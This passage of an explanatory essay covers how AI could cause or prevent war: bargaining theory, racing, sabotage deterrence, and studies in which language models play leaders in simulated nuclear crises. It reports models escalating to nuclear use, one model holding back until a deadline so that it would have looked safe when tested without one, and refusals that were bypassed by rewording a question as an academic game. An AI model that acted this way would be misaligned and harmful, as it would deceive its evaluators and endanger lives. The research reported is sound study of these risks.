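War destroys lives and wealth, so two states with a dispute could both do better by agreeing in advance on roughly the terms they would reach by fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why even sensible leaders sometimes fail to do this. States may misjudge each other's strength or resolve, be unable to trust promises about the future, or want something they cannot divide. This is the bargaining theory of war, and most arguments about AI and war are about whether AI makes these obstacles larger or smaller.

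Suppose states A and B both claim a territory worth 100. A would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. Fighting is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B, so both prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70 to fighting. Misjudgment can make such a deal impossible. If A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and B thinks its own chance is 60%, A will demand at least 70 and B at least 50, which adds up to more than the 100 available.

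Now suppose that both sides know the odds but the odds are about to change. A would win with a probability of 80% this year and only 20% next year. The territory yields 100 in each of the two years, and the winner of a war this year keeps it for both. Fighting now is worth

0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150

to A. If A keeps the peace, it can get at most 100 this year. Next year B could expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from a war, so it would leave A no more than 30. Peace is therefore worth at most 130 to A, and A attacks, even if B offers the whole territory this year.

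A deal that gave A 155 and B 45 over the two years would be better for both than fighting, since war now is worth only 30 to B. But at least 55 of A's share would have to come next year, when B could get 70 by fighting, and nothing would make B keep its promise. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021), which applies this logic to trade barriers between rivals, notes that such a war can be averted only if it would cost the declining state enough. If war cost each side 70, A could expect only 90 from fighting, which is less than the 100 B could hand over immediately.

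A nuclear war would do far more damage than any territory is worth, so nuclear weapons usually make attacks of this kind senseless. But a state that expected to lose its independence would also have far more to lose by staying at peace.

### How a race could provoke an attack

Some strategists expect superintelligence to give whoever controls it first a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other country. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince a rival that foresaw this that it would not use the advantage to threaten the rival's survival. A public promise would usually be somewhat credible because breaking it would damage America's reputation, but a country that nobody could resist might care little about its reputation. The leaders who made the promise might also leave office, or change their minds once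 they had so much power.

Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible if the rival is unsure what will happen, as it probably would be. A preventive attack makes sense to the rival only if

*a* × *b* × *c* × *s* × *L* > *W*,

where *a* is the chance that a decisive advantage is possible at all, *b* the chance that the other side will get it, *c* the chance that it would use it to destroy the rival, and *s* the chance that an attack would prevent all this. *L* is what the rival stands to lose, and *W* is the expected cost of attacking, including the risk of nuclear war. Suppose that *L* is 100, *W* is 5, and each of the four chances is 50%. The left side comes to 6.25, so attack looks worthwhile. If reassurance lowers *c* to 30%, the left side falls to 3.75 and the rival holds back. But if progress in AI then raises *a* and *b* to 90%, it climbs to about 12. Promises that are good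 enough today may not be good enough later.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that any state would attack to stop a rival's AI programme. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, strikes on data centres might not end the programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Politicians also seem less likely to dismiss superintelligence than they did, since President Trump now proclaims that "whoever wins AI, wins". Patell and Guest say that scholars differ enormously on how likely preventive war is. They place Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who propose a system of deterrence for AI, near the high end and researchers at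 RAND near the low end.

A race could also cause a war without any plan to stop a rival's programme. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would make an existing dispute there more likely to turn into war.

### Hidden missiles and faster decisions

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to hit back after a surprise attack. Besides preventive war, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe three ways AI could undermine deterrence. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every cognitive task.) AI could help a state find its enemy's missiles and submarines. Autonomous weapons could cause serious damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, or could disable the systems that control nuclear forces. Armies that relied on AI for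 decisions might have less time to notice mistakes and call the other side.

Finding most of the enemy's weapons isn't enough. Suppose a country hides 100 missile launchers and an attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

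Even with a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, the attacker would more likely than not face retaliation. This supports Fearon's more recent argument that countermeasures could defeat such attacks even if a superintelligence planned them. But the calculation assumes that launchers fail independently. They could all fail together if an AI found a flaw they shared or blocked the order to fire. Small arsenals are also easier to destroy. With only ten launchers, the same odds give a 90% chance that none survives.

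Fear of such an attack could be dangerous even if the attack would fail. A government that thinks it may lose its missiles has a reason to keep them on higher alert and to fire on weaker evidence. Some governments might hand part of the launch decision to machines. Several states have given assurances that they won't, but the Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system known as the "dead hand", and Rendall and colleagues suggest that a similar system might appeal to weaker nuclear powers that are losing ground. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played national leaders in simulated nuclear crises. In every game about a change in the balance of power, they argued for acting before the change happened.

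AI could also make misjudgment more common. AI capability can't be counted from satellite images the way missiles can, and tests of it are often wrong. One side might have secretly broken into the other's military networks. Each side could therefore enter a crisis expecting to win, as A and B did in the first example.

### Smaller wars as a route to larger ones

Most writing on AI and war is about the great powers. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) ask whether civil wars, proxy wars and other smaller conflicts might be at least a tenth as important a source of catastrophe as great-power conflict. They test three hypotheses: these smaller conflicts make great-power war more likely (H1), increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism (H2), and increase the expected harm from losing control of AI (H3).

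For H1, they multiply the rate of smaller conflicts by the share that draw in great powers on opposite sides, the share of those that create pressure to escalate, and the share in which attempts to calm the crisis fail. The result is very sensitive to the last factor. Suppose there are 60 conflicts, rival great powers join one in five, and one in five of those comes close to a direct clash, which makes 2.4 dangerous crises on average. If diplomacy defuses 99% of them, the expected number of great-power wars is 0.024. If it defuses 95%, the number is five times higher, at 0.12.

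Kempkey and colleagues therefore focus mostly on whether AI would weaken what calmed crises in the Cold War, such as hours to decide, private channels between leaders, and some distance between a superpower and the forces it armed. Disinformation and fast autonomous weapons could weaken all of these, while better early warning could strengthen them. The main difficulty for their argument is that none of the Cold War's dozens of proxy wars became a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They answer that the danger was high and that leaders managed it, sometimes barely. American warning systems, for example, produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984.

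The record may be less reassuring than Kempkey and colleagues allow. They describe the Korean War as beginning as a civil conflict, so anyone who counts it as a great-power war has one case of a smaller war becoming a larger one.

For H2, Kempkey and colleagues argue that conflict zones teach practical skills that people cannot easily learn from a computer. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, although so far human skill has spread, not AI. H3 is the most speculative because it depends on armed groups and weak states getting very capable AI and deploying it hastily. They judge only the direction of each effect and warn that the effects may be small. They also decline to estimate the risk of great-power war, so they can't say whether smaller wars reach their one-tenth threshold.

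### How AI could make war less likely

AI could also reduce each of Fearon's obstacles. Rendall and colleagues accept that it might give leaders better information and be less prone than humans to judgments distorted by emotions and blind spots. Two governments that trusted the same forecast of a war would have less reason to fight it. AI could also help monitor arms control treaties, for example by checking satellite images, and might allow states to make promises they could not break. In the second example, a binding promise would make the 155–45 deal possible and remove A's reason to attack. However, states could use the same ability to make binding threats.

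Treaties that limit AI may need verification most, but they are harder to check than treaties that limit missiles, because software is easy to copy and hide, and inspectors would have to see systems that governments and companies want to keep secret. Large data centres are easier to find, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and chips to make them less necessary over time.

Economic growth could make conquest less worthwhile. If growth raised the cost of war from 10 to 70 in the example while the territory stayed worth 100, A would no longer attack. Scarcity might also fade as a cause of conflict. But countries rarely grow at the same speed, and uneven growth causes the shift in power from A to B. Growth therefore helps most if it reaches the rivals at about the same time. Even then, it would do little to settle disputes over things wealth cannot supply, such as rule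 over Taiwan or first place among nations.

Another argument is that superintelligence would protect humanity from other dangers. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk into chains of premises. Five speakers made versions of this argument, in six chains. They argued that humanity faces threats such as nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and climate change, that advanced AI could identify and solve them, and that AI is therefore more likely to save humanity from destroying itself than to destroy it. Twelve speakers argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would eliminate humanity.

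Koçak and colleagues found that when optimists and pessimists on existential risk contradicted each other, about 40% of the underlying disagreements concerned cause and effect, 26% concerned forecasts, and only 11% concerned values. Better evidence could therefore narrow much of the dispute, in principle. However, the podcast guests they studied are not a representative sample of experts, and Koçak and colleagues do not judge whether the arguments are sound.

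The optimists' conclusion doesn't follow from their premises, because an AI that could solve these problems might not be used to solve them, and might create others. An AI that can design vaccines may also help someone design a pathogen, so the net effect depends on whether defenders or attackers gain more. A vaccine can protect people whether or not the pathogen's maker agrees, but nuclear arsenals exist because governments want them. To remove the nuclear threat, a superintelligence would have to persuade those governments, make their weapons useless or overpower them.

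### The case for racing

Many people who fear a rival's superintelligence conclude that their own country should build it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in a series of essays, *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that superintelligence would bring decisive economic and military power, and that the survival of the free world would depend on staying ahead of China. He also thought a healthy lead would be good for safety, because the United States could use part of it to make its systems safe and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

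Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the dispute as a game between two states. The first row below shows one state's payoffs as supporters of racing see them, and the second shows those payoffs after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main objections. The last two rows use invented numbers for games that the columnist Kluth applies to AI in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*. Only the order of the numbers within each row matters.

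| | Neither races | Only this state races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing (prisoner's dilemma) | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After the objections | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would do better if neither raced than if both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race, because haste makes catastrophe more likely. If a race doubled the pace of AI development, for example, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next arrived. Supporters of racing reply that safety research needs advanced systems to study. That is a fair point, but access to those systems doesn't help with dangers that call for new laws or treaties.

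They also reduce the benefit of racing alone, because dominance may require a lead of many generations and a rival can shrink that lead by stealing the model. On a common scale of five security levels, the leading AI companies are usually thought to be at level two or three, too low to keep out a determined state. Theft would take away the time that Aschenbrenner hoped the leader would use for safety work.

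Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice, but on their revised numbers this is true only in a narrow sense. A state that races does as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so even a slight suspicion that the rival will race favours racing. Holding back can be the better choice only if mutual restraint is worth more than leading alone. They argue that cooperation would bring further benefits, such as joint safety research, which would turn the game into a stag hunt. A state should then hold back, on the numbers above, if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

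A race might also end in something worse than domination by a rival, such as extinction. The race would then be a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, but both crash if neither swerves. A state that was sure its rival would race should give way, but each would want to convince the other that it would never stop, so the risk of a worse outcome would not necessarily make the race safer.

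What the United States and China believe about each other partly determines which game they are in. Both papers against racing find little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and Rendall and colleagues add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. A secret programme might leave little public evidence, but a state that races because it wrongly thinks its rival is racing may prompt that rival to start. Rendall and colleagues also object to Aschenbrenner's assumptions that China would not attack first and that the American government would want strong safety rules once it was ahead.

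### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to stop the race without requiring rivals to trust each other. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state would warn its rivals that it will disable any project that seems close to a decisive advantage, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattack, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. If every state expects this, none gains by rushing ahead. In the earlier example, MAIM is meant to keep the balance of power from shifting at all, so that A never has a reason for full-scale war.

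Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some merit in deterring states from building dangerous AI by threatening sabotage, since even a temporary halt would leave more time for safety work. Their main worry is escalation. If better security made sabotage and cyberattacks useless, states could only threaten missile strikes, so deterrence would depend on threatening the preventive war it was meant to avoid. A state might also bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a dangerous system there.

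MAIM also works only if everyone understands and believes in it. Nuclear deterrence has a fairly clear trigger, because a nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else. No comparable event shows when an AI project has become intolerable, and that point would move as the technology improved. Once developers no longer needed huge data centres, there would be fewer obvious targets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether deterrence or an open race would carry the greater risk of nuclear war. They expect deterrence to slow AI for a while at best, so it would need to lead to agreements before it stopped working.

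### Peace through dominance

If one power or one AI system became far stronger than all others, wars between states might end, because nobody would misjudge who would win and no rival could expect to catch up. Something similar already happens within states, where citizens mostly settle disputes in court because the police are stronger than any of them. Rendall and colleagues describe the change as a move from anarchy to hierarchy. They warn that if people lost control of a superintelligence, it might take the top of that hierarchy itself.

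Complete and permanent dominance by one country would probably end wars between states, but the argument barely covers the transition to it. Rivals have the strongest reason to attack just before one side becomes unbeatable, so pursuing a final peace this way could cause the worst war in history. A leading country that fell short of full dominance might frighten its rivals without being able to disarm them.

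Hierarchy also does not end war by itself. Most of the conflicts of 2025 took place within countries, usually ones with a government that claimed to be in charge. A world ruler would have to prevent rebellions and splits within its own ranks. Superintelligence might make this possible by enabling constant surveillance and replacing soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, with loyal machines. But the same tools would make the ruler impossible to remove, so the more reliably dominance prevented civil war, the closer it would come to lock-in.

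Mass killing could continue even if war ended, since a ruler whom nobody could resist could kill people without a war. Seven of the podcast speakers in Koçak and colleagues' study feared that concentrated AI power would allow authoritarian control, possibly permanently. Supporters of American dominance reply that a democracy would use its power more gently than a dictatorship. That may be true at first, but Rendall and colleagues point out that a monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator at home. Patell and Guest's concern about leaders changing their minds also applies to citizens as much as to foreign rivals.

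Peace through dominance therefore replaces a risk of war with a risk of lock-in, or of extinction if the dominant system has the wrong goals. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the moral question of how bad lock-in would be. States might not have to make this exchange, because they could put the most advanced AI research under joint control, as American planners proposed for atomic energy in 1946. Those plans failed, partly for reasons that would apply again, but they offered a way to seek peace without one country dominating the others.

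### How large each effect is, and which comes first

These arguments describe ways AI could cause or prevent war, but they include no measurements of how large any effect would be. Counting the arguments on each side would not help, because one large effect can outweigh many small ones. The timing of the effects also matters. The invented figures below start from a 0.5% yearly risk of great-power war. In the rows with AI, the risk rises during a dangerous transition and then falls to 0.05% a year.

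| | Chance of war in the first 10 years | Chance of war in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 5% | 22% |
| 10 dangerous years at 1.5% | 14% | 16% |
| 10 dangerous years at 2.5% | 22% | 24% |
| 20 dangerous years at 1.5% | 14% | 27% |

In the second row, AI nearly triples the risk of war in the first decade but lowers it over 50 years. With a longer or more dangerous transition, AI raises the risk over both periods. Optimists and pessimists could therefore disagree about the result even if they agreed about every mechanism.

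The table is also based on the assumption that the dangerous years come first, which may not be true. Reliable ways to verify treaties might be developed before any country comes close to a decisive advantage, which could make the transition much safer, or only afterwards, when it might be too late. Governments can influence this order. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing AI safety research for the same reason, because no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

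## Experiments and field evidence on AI in conflict

Researchers have begun to test some of the arguments about AI and war. Some have language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders in simulated crises. Others study how people make decisions when a machine advises them. Armies now use such systems in real wars, though little is public about how well they work.

### How a war game between language models works

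*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated world of eight invented nations, each with its own goals, history and army. In each game, one language model played all eight nations for 14 simulated days. Each day it received a description of the world, wrote a short private assessment for each nation, and picked up to three actions from a list of 27 that ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. It could also send any number of messages. A second model then summarised the consequences. The prompts described the models' actions as having real consequences and did not mention a simulation.

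To measure escalation, Rivera and colleagues sorted the actions into six levels of severity, numbered *x* = 1 to 6, and gave each action a score of

2ˣ − 4.

De-escalation scores −2, ordinary business 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear attack 60. A nation that de-escalated once, postured once and escalated non-violently once in a day would score −2 + 4 + 12 = 14. The table gives averages over ten games that began without any conflict.

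| Model | Violent actions | Nuclear attacks | Average daily score per nation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.21% | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.6% | 0.20% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |

The score is an imperfect measure of danger because it adds up everything a nation does. Llama-2-Chat has the lowest score in the table, although it launched nuclear attacks. GPT-4 scored twice as high without a single violent act, but it took about three times as many actions, many of them posturing. The percentages can also mislead. Nuclear attacks made up only 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions, but it took nearly 600 actions per game, so that comes to 1.2 nuclear attacks per game.

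None of the models calmed a situation to a statistically significant degree, and all of them built up their armies even when nobody had attacked. But GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons in these games, or in the 20 more that each model played starting from an invasion or a cyberattack.

GPT-4-Base is the raw version of GPT-4, without the later training on human ratings that makes a chatbot cautious and helpful. Its output gave this reason for one simulated nuclear attack: "We have it! Let's use it." Armies are unlikely to deploy such a model, but Rivera and colleagues point out that people can undo a model's safety training fairly easily. The difference in behavior between the two versions of GPT-4 suggests that a language model's willingness to escalate depends heavily on its training.

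### Models compared with human experts

In *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with people, because a war game played only by machines can't show whether people would have done better. They ran a game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China with 214 national-security experts, and had language models simulate the same teams. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but they could be more aggressive and changed more with details of the scenario. The simulated debates were also strangely harmonious. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the models chose, so the models are poor substitutes for a group of real people who disagree.

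Later writers sometimes mention only the models' aggression. The broad agreement between models and experts matters as much, because it means the aggression did not simply originate with the models. They may have learned much of their behavior from human writing about strategy, which Rivera and colleagues suggest covers how crises escalate more than how they end.

### Nuclear crises in 21 games

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers, 18 against one another and three against copies of themselves. Each turn, both players assessed the crisis and forecast the opponent's next move. They then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender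 to all-out nuclear war.

In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for the battlefield. The table shows how often each model crossed each threshold.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out nuclear war | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
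| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from minor ones to surrender, and no model ever chose any of them, even when it was losing badly. After 268 nuclear threats and attacks, the opponent lowered its level of violence only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 played more aggressively and won more often when games had a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons once in six appearances and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it used them in all eight of its games and won six. In one of these, it held back for 18 turns, and its opponent, Gemini, came to expect restraint. GPT-5.2 then launched a large nuclear strike on the last turn before the deadline. Anyone who had tested it only in games without a deadline would have judged it safe.

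The figures rest on small numbers and some debatable design choices. Payne included random accidents that replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, and these caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. A LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the accidents could only escalate a conflict and happened only after a player had reached the nuclear part of the scale. They may also have raised the rate of tactical nuclear use, since the opponent could not tell an accident from an attack. Some scenarios also included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again, which is close to an instruction to attack. Every game produced a winner, even after an all-out nuclear war that in reality might have ruined both sides.

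Payne concludes that the taboo on using nuclear weapons hardly restrained these models, though they did seem to respect a higher barrier between limited use and all-out war. Only one of the three all-out wars was a deliberate choice, by Gemini. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, neither side used a nuclear weapon in 40 turns, which suggests that models can show restraint when their opponents do too.

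### Later tests and the effect of wording

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reduces the game to one decision. Two fictional nations compete for a resource, but only one has nuclear weapons, and the other cannot retaliate. The researchers wrote nine rounds of rising tension in advance and asked nine models to choose the last move, from doing nothing to a nuclear launch. They varied only the language of the prompt, and in the paper's title they suggest asking in Japanese. Deterrence gives a model no reason to hold back in this scenario, so the game mostly tests whether the model has scruples about killing.

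While preparing that experiment, the researchers asked models directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, and several, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer. When the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game, all nine models took part. A refusal is therefore weak protection if a military user can get an answer by rewording the question. But war games may also overstate how likely models are to recommend a real attack, because the game format makes them less cautious.

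Researchers are also testing models in a wider range of situations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation, which should give models more chances to show restraint than a crisis with a winner and a loser.

### What war games leave out

These experiments are good evidence that models differ, and that the same model can behave quite differently when the deadline or the wording changes. They are not evidence that AI has a 95% chance of starting a nuclear war. The yearly chance that an AI system launches nuclear weapons on its own authority is roughly

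*h* × *c* × *l*,

where *h* is the chance that a state has handed it the launch decision, *c* is the yearly chance of a crisis serious enough for this to matter, and *l* is the chance that the system then launches. War games bear only on *l*. If *h* is 1% and *c* is 2%, even an *l* of 95% gives a yearly risk of about 0.02%. If *h* were 50%, the risk would be about 1% a year, higher than most estimates of the present risk of nuclear war from all causes.

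A state might have a reason to raise *h*. A leader's threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if the leader would probably die too, but an automatic system cannot back down out of fear. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that automation could therefore make nuclear threats more effective. They tested the idea on more than 100 sitting British MPs and more than 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, Russia attacks Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. Some participants read that humans would decide whether to strike, and others read that a machine would launch the strike as soon as it detected NATO forces.

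Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* reports that the automatic threat made the public about 13% more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and made MPs about 9% more likely to favour giving up the defence of Estonia. Most participants did not change their position. The effect is modest, but it might still tempt a government. A government could get some of the benefit by merely claiming to have such a system, because opponents would have to plan for it without knowing whether it existed.

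Still, no nuclear state is known to have given an AI model authority to launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the fear of an AI launching nuclear weapons crowds out more realistic fears. The more likely danger is that people will keep control of the decision but make it badly because of an AI system's output.

### Whether people trust machine advice too much

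Automation bias is accepting a machine's advice too readily, and algorithm aversion is rejecting it too readily. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment on both, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft, some of them with advice from an AI. People who knew nothing about AI were slightly averse to the advice. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Officers who have had only a short training course might therefore be the most likely to trust AI too much.

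Higher stakes may make people less willing to rely on AI. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a study that found strong evidence of aversion to AI advice, rather than the automation bias usually feared, especially when an attack might kill many civilians. Participants evaluated the advice more thoughtfully when the system explained its reasons. This is encouraging, but a survey participant has more time than an officer facing incoming missiles, and a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could do harm.

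In 2003, American crews of the largely automated Patriot air-defence system shot down a British and an American aircraft after the system misidentified them as threats. In 1983, by contrast, Stanislav Petrov was right to distrust his computer. Whether it is safer to trust or distrust a machine depends on how often it is wrong and whether people can tell when it is.

This makes it possible for a better warning system to increase the danger. Suppose a system raises one serious false alarm a year, and leaders would launch in response to one in 1,000 of them. The yearly risk of an accidental war is 0.1%. A better system raises a false alarm only once in ten years, but leaders have learned to trust it and would act on one in 50. The risk is now

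0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002,

or 0.2% a year, twice as high as before. If leaders would act on only one in 200, the risk would instead fall by half, to 0.05%. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how leaders' trust would change. But they show why a low error rate alone cannot settle whether AI makes early warning safer.

### Overloaded leaders

Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2026, Slovic and Lin argue in *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that today's AI can raise the risk of nuclear war even when its information is accurate. Their argument starts from psychic numbing, which means that people's feelings tend not to keep up with the number of victims.

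*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants imagined a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. They could choose to continue the war or to end it sooner, with no more American troop deaths, by a nuclear strike on a large city. Support for the strike was 31.6% among those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% among those told it would kill 2 million, a drop of only four percentage points for twenty times as many deaths.

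Later, the participants saw both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1%, so comparing the strikes made participants somewhat more sensitive to the number of deaths. But support for one strike or the other rose to 40%, because killing 100,000 people now looked moderate. Whoever draws up a list of options can therefore shift the choice without saying anything false.

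Slovic and Lin expect AI to make these weaknesses worse. Warnings, images and interpretations can reach a leader faster than anyone can take them in. In one example, an AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official reads the movement as a possible preparation for attack. Under such pressure, leaders can focus on an immediate aim, such as saving troops, and neglect the distant and abstract prospect of a nuclear famine. Slovic and Lin want institutions that protect leaders from their own worst impulses, because more accurate information would not be enough.

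The survey supports the first half of this argument much better than the second. It didn't involve AI, and its respondents were members of the public rather than presidents with advisers. Whether AI would overload leaders also depends on how it is used. Software that generates large numbers of reports could also condense them into one page, which might help a tired official think clearly or might leave out a crucial doubt.

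### Mediation, early warning and verification

The evidence that AI can help people settle disputes is no weaker, although the disputes are milder. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind recruited more than 5,000 people in Britain to discuss divisive policy questions in small groups. Each person wrote an opinion. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it. People preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The final statements also gave weight to the minority's criticisms.

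A 56% preference for the AI mediator is a small lead over the human mediators, but an AI can work with thousands of groups at once. It is less clear how much of this carries over to war. Hostile states fail to make deals because they have territory to lose, reasons to lie about what they would accept, and a need to trust each other afterward. Tessler's participants faced none of these obstacles. An AI mediator might still help word a ceasefire, or show two publics that they disagree less than they think.

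Forecasts of conflict could help governments act before the fighting starts. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone et al., 2010) describes a model that used only a few facts about each country, such as its type of government and its infant mortality. Two years ahead, the model could distinguish countries that would fall into serious instability from those that would stay stable with over 80% accuracy. Even at that accuracy, most warnings can be false because outbreaks are rare. Suppose three countries out of 150 are about to collapse into conflict, and the model is right about 80% of countries of both kinds. On average, it will flag 2.4 of the three, along with about 29 countries that would have stayed peaceful, so about 12 of every 13 warnings would be false.

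Past violence is the best single predictor of future violence, but it is of little use in a country that has been at peace. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, 2022) addresses this problem by using machine learning on more than four million newspaper articles to detect rising tension in such countries. It estimates that acting on the forecasts could still save a great deal of money. False alarms do little harm when the response is to send a diplomat or an aid programme to a peaceful country, but the same error rate would be intolerable in a nuclear warning system. None of this work concerns great-power war, for which there are far too few past cases to train a model.

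The best evidence on AI for verification comes from searching satellite images. Richard Marcum and colleagues at the University of Missouri (2017) trained a system to find Chinese anti-aircraft missile sites in an area of about 90,000 square kilometres. Analysts using the system completed the search in 42 minutes, compared with 60 hours without it, and were about as accurate. Inspectors could use such a tool to check much more territory. But these sites are easier to find than mobile launchers or software because they have a distinctive shape and are not hidden. An attacker could also use such a system to find missiles.

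### Military use and human control by late 2026

The American military was still testing language models for planning when Rivera and colleagues wrote their paper. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reports that Anthropic's Claude, combined with the military's Maven system for analysing intelligence, has since become a daily tool across most of the American armed forces. In February 2026, Anthropic said the Department of Defense could not use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

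American forces also used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in their operations in Iran, according to Paul Scharre and Michael Depp in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. Nobody has published how often these systems were wrong or how often officers overruled them, so their use in a war the United States chose to fight provides little evidence about whether they make wars more likely.

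Nuclear forces are adopting AI more slowly. Scharre and Depp say that using AI in nuclear operations is a lower priority at the Pentagon for now, although work continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of command systems. Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American early-warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically. The United States is modernising its nuclear command network, and AI could change how that network checks such warnings and presents them to commanders.

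The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* gives a more alarmed account. It uses contracts, government documents and commanders' statements to argue that AI is entering "left of launch" work, meaning efforts to predict an enemy's missile launch and prevent it. A mistaken prediction could lead to an attack on a country that had not launched anything.

Several governments have promised to keep humans in charge of decisions about using nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made a similar commitment. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control the decision to use them. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials discuss why that agreement is only a starting point.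 Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) proposes extending it to all nuclear-armed states, or getting their leaders to make separate promises if a joint statement is too difficult.

The agreement between Biden and Xi includes no way to check that either side keeps to it. It also covers only the decision to launch, not the warnings and advice that lead up to it. A leader who launched because an AI had mistaken an exercise for an attack would not have broken the agreement. Chatham House adds that peacetime data may not prepare a system for a crisis, and real nuclear crises are too rare to supply much data. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* therefore urges every country with nuclear weapons to review its systems for new ways AI could make them fail.

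## How health bodies and governments rank threats on one scale

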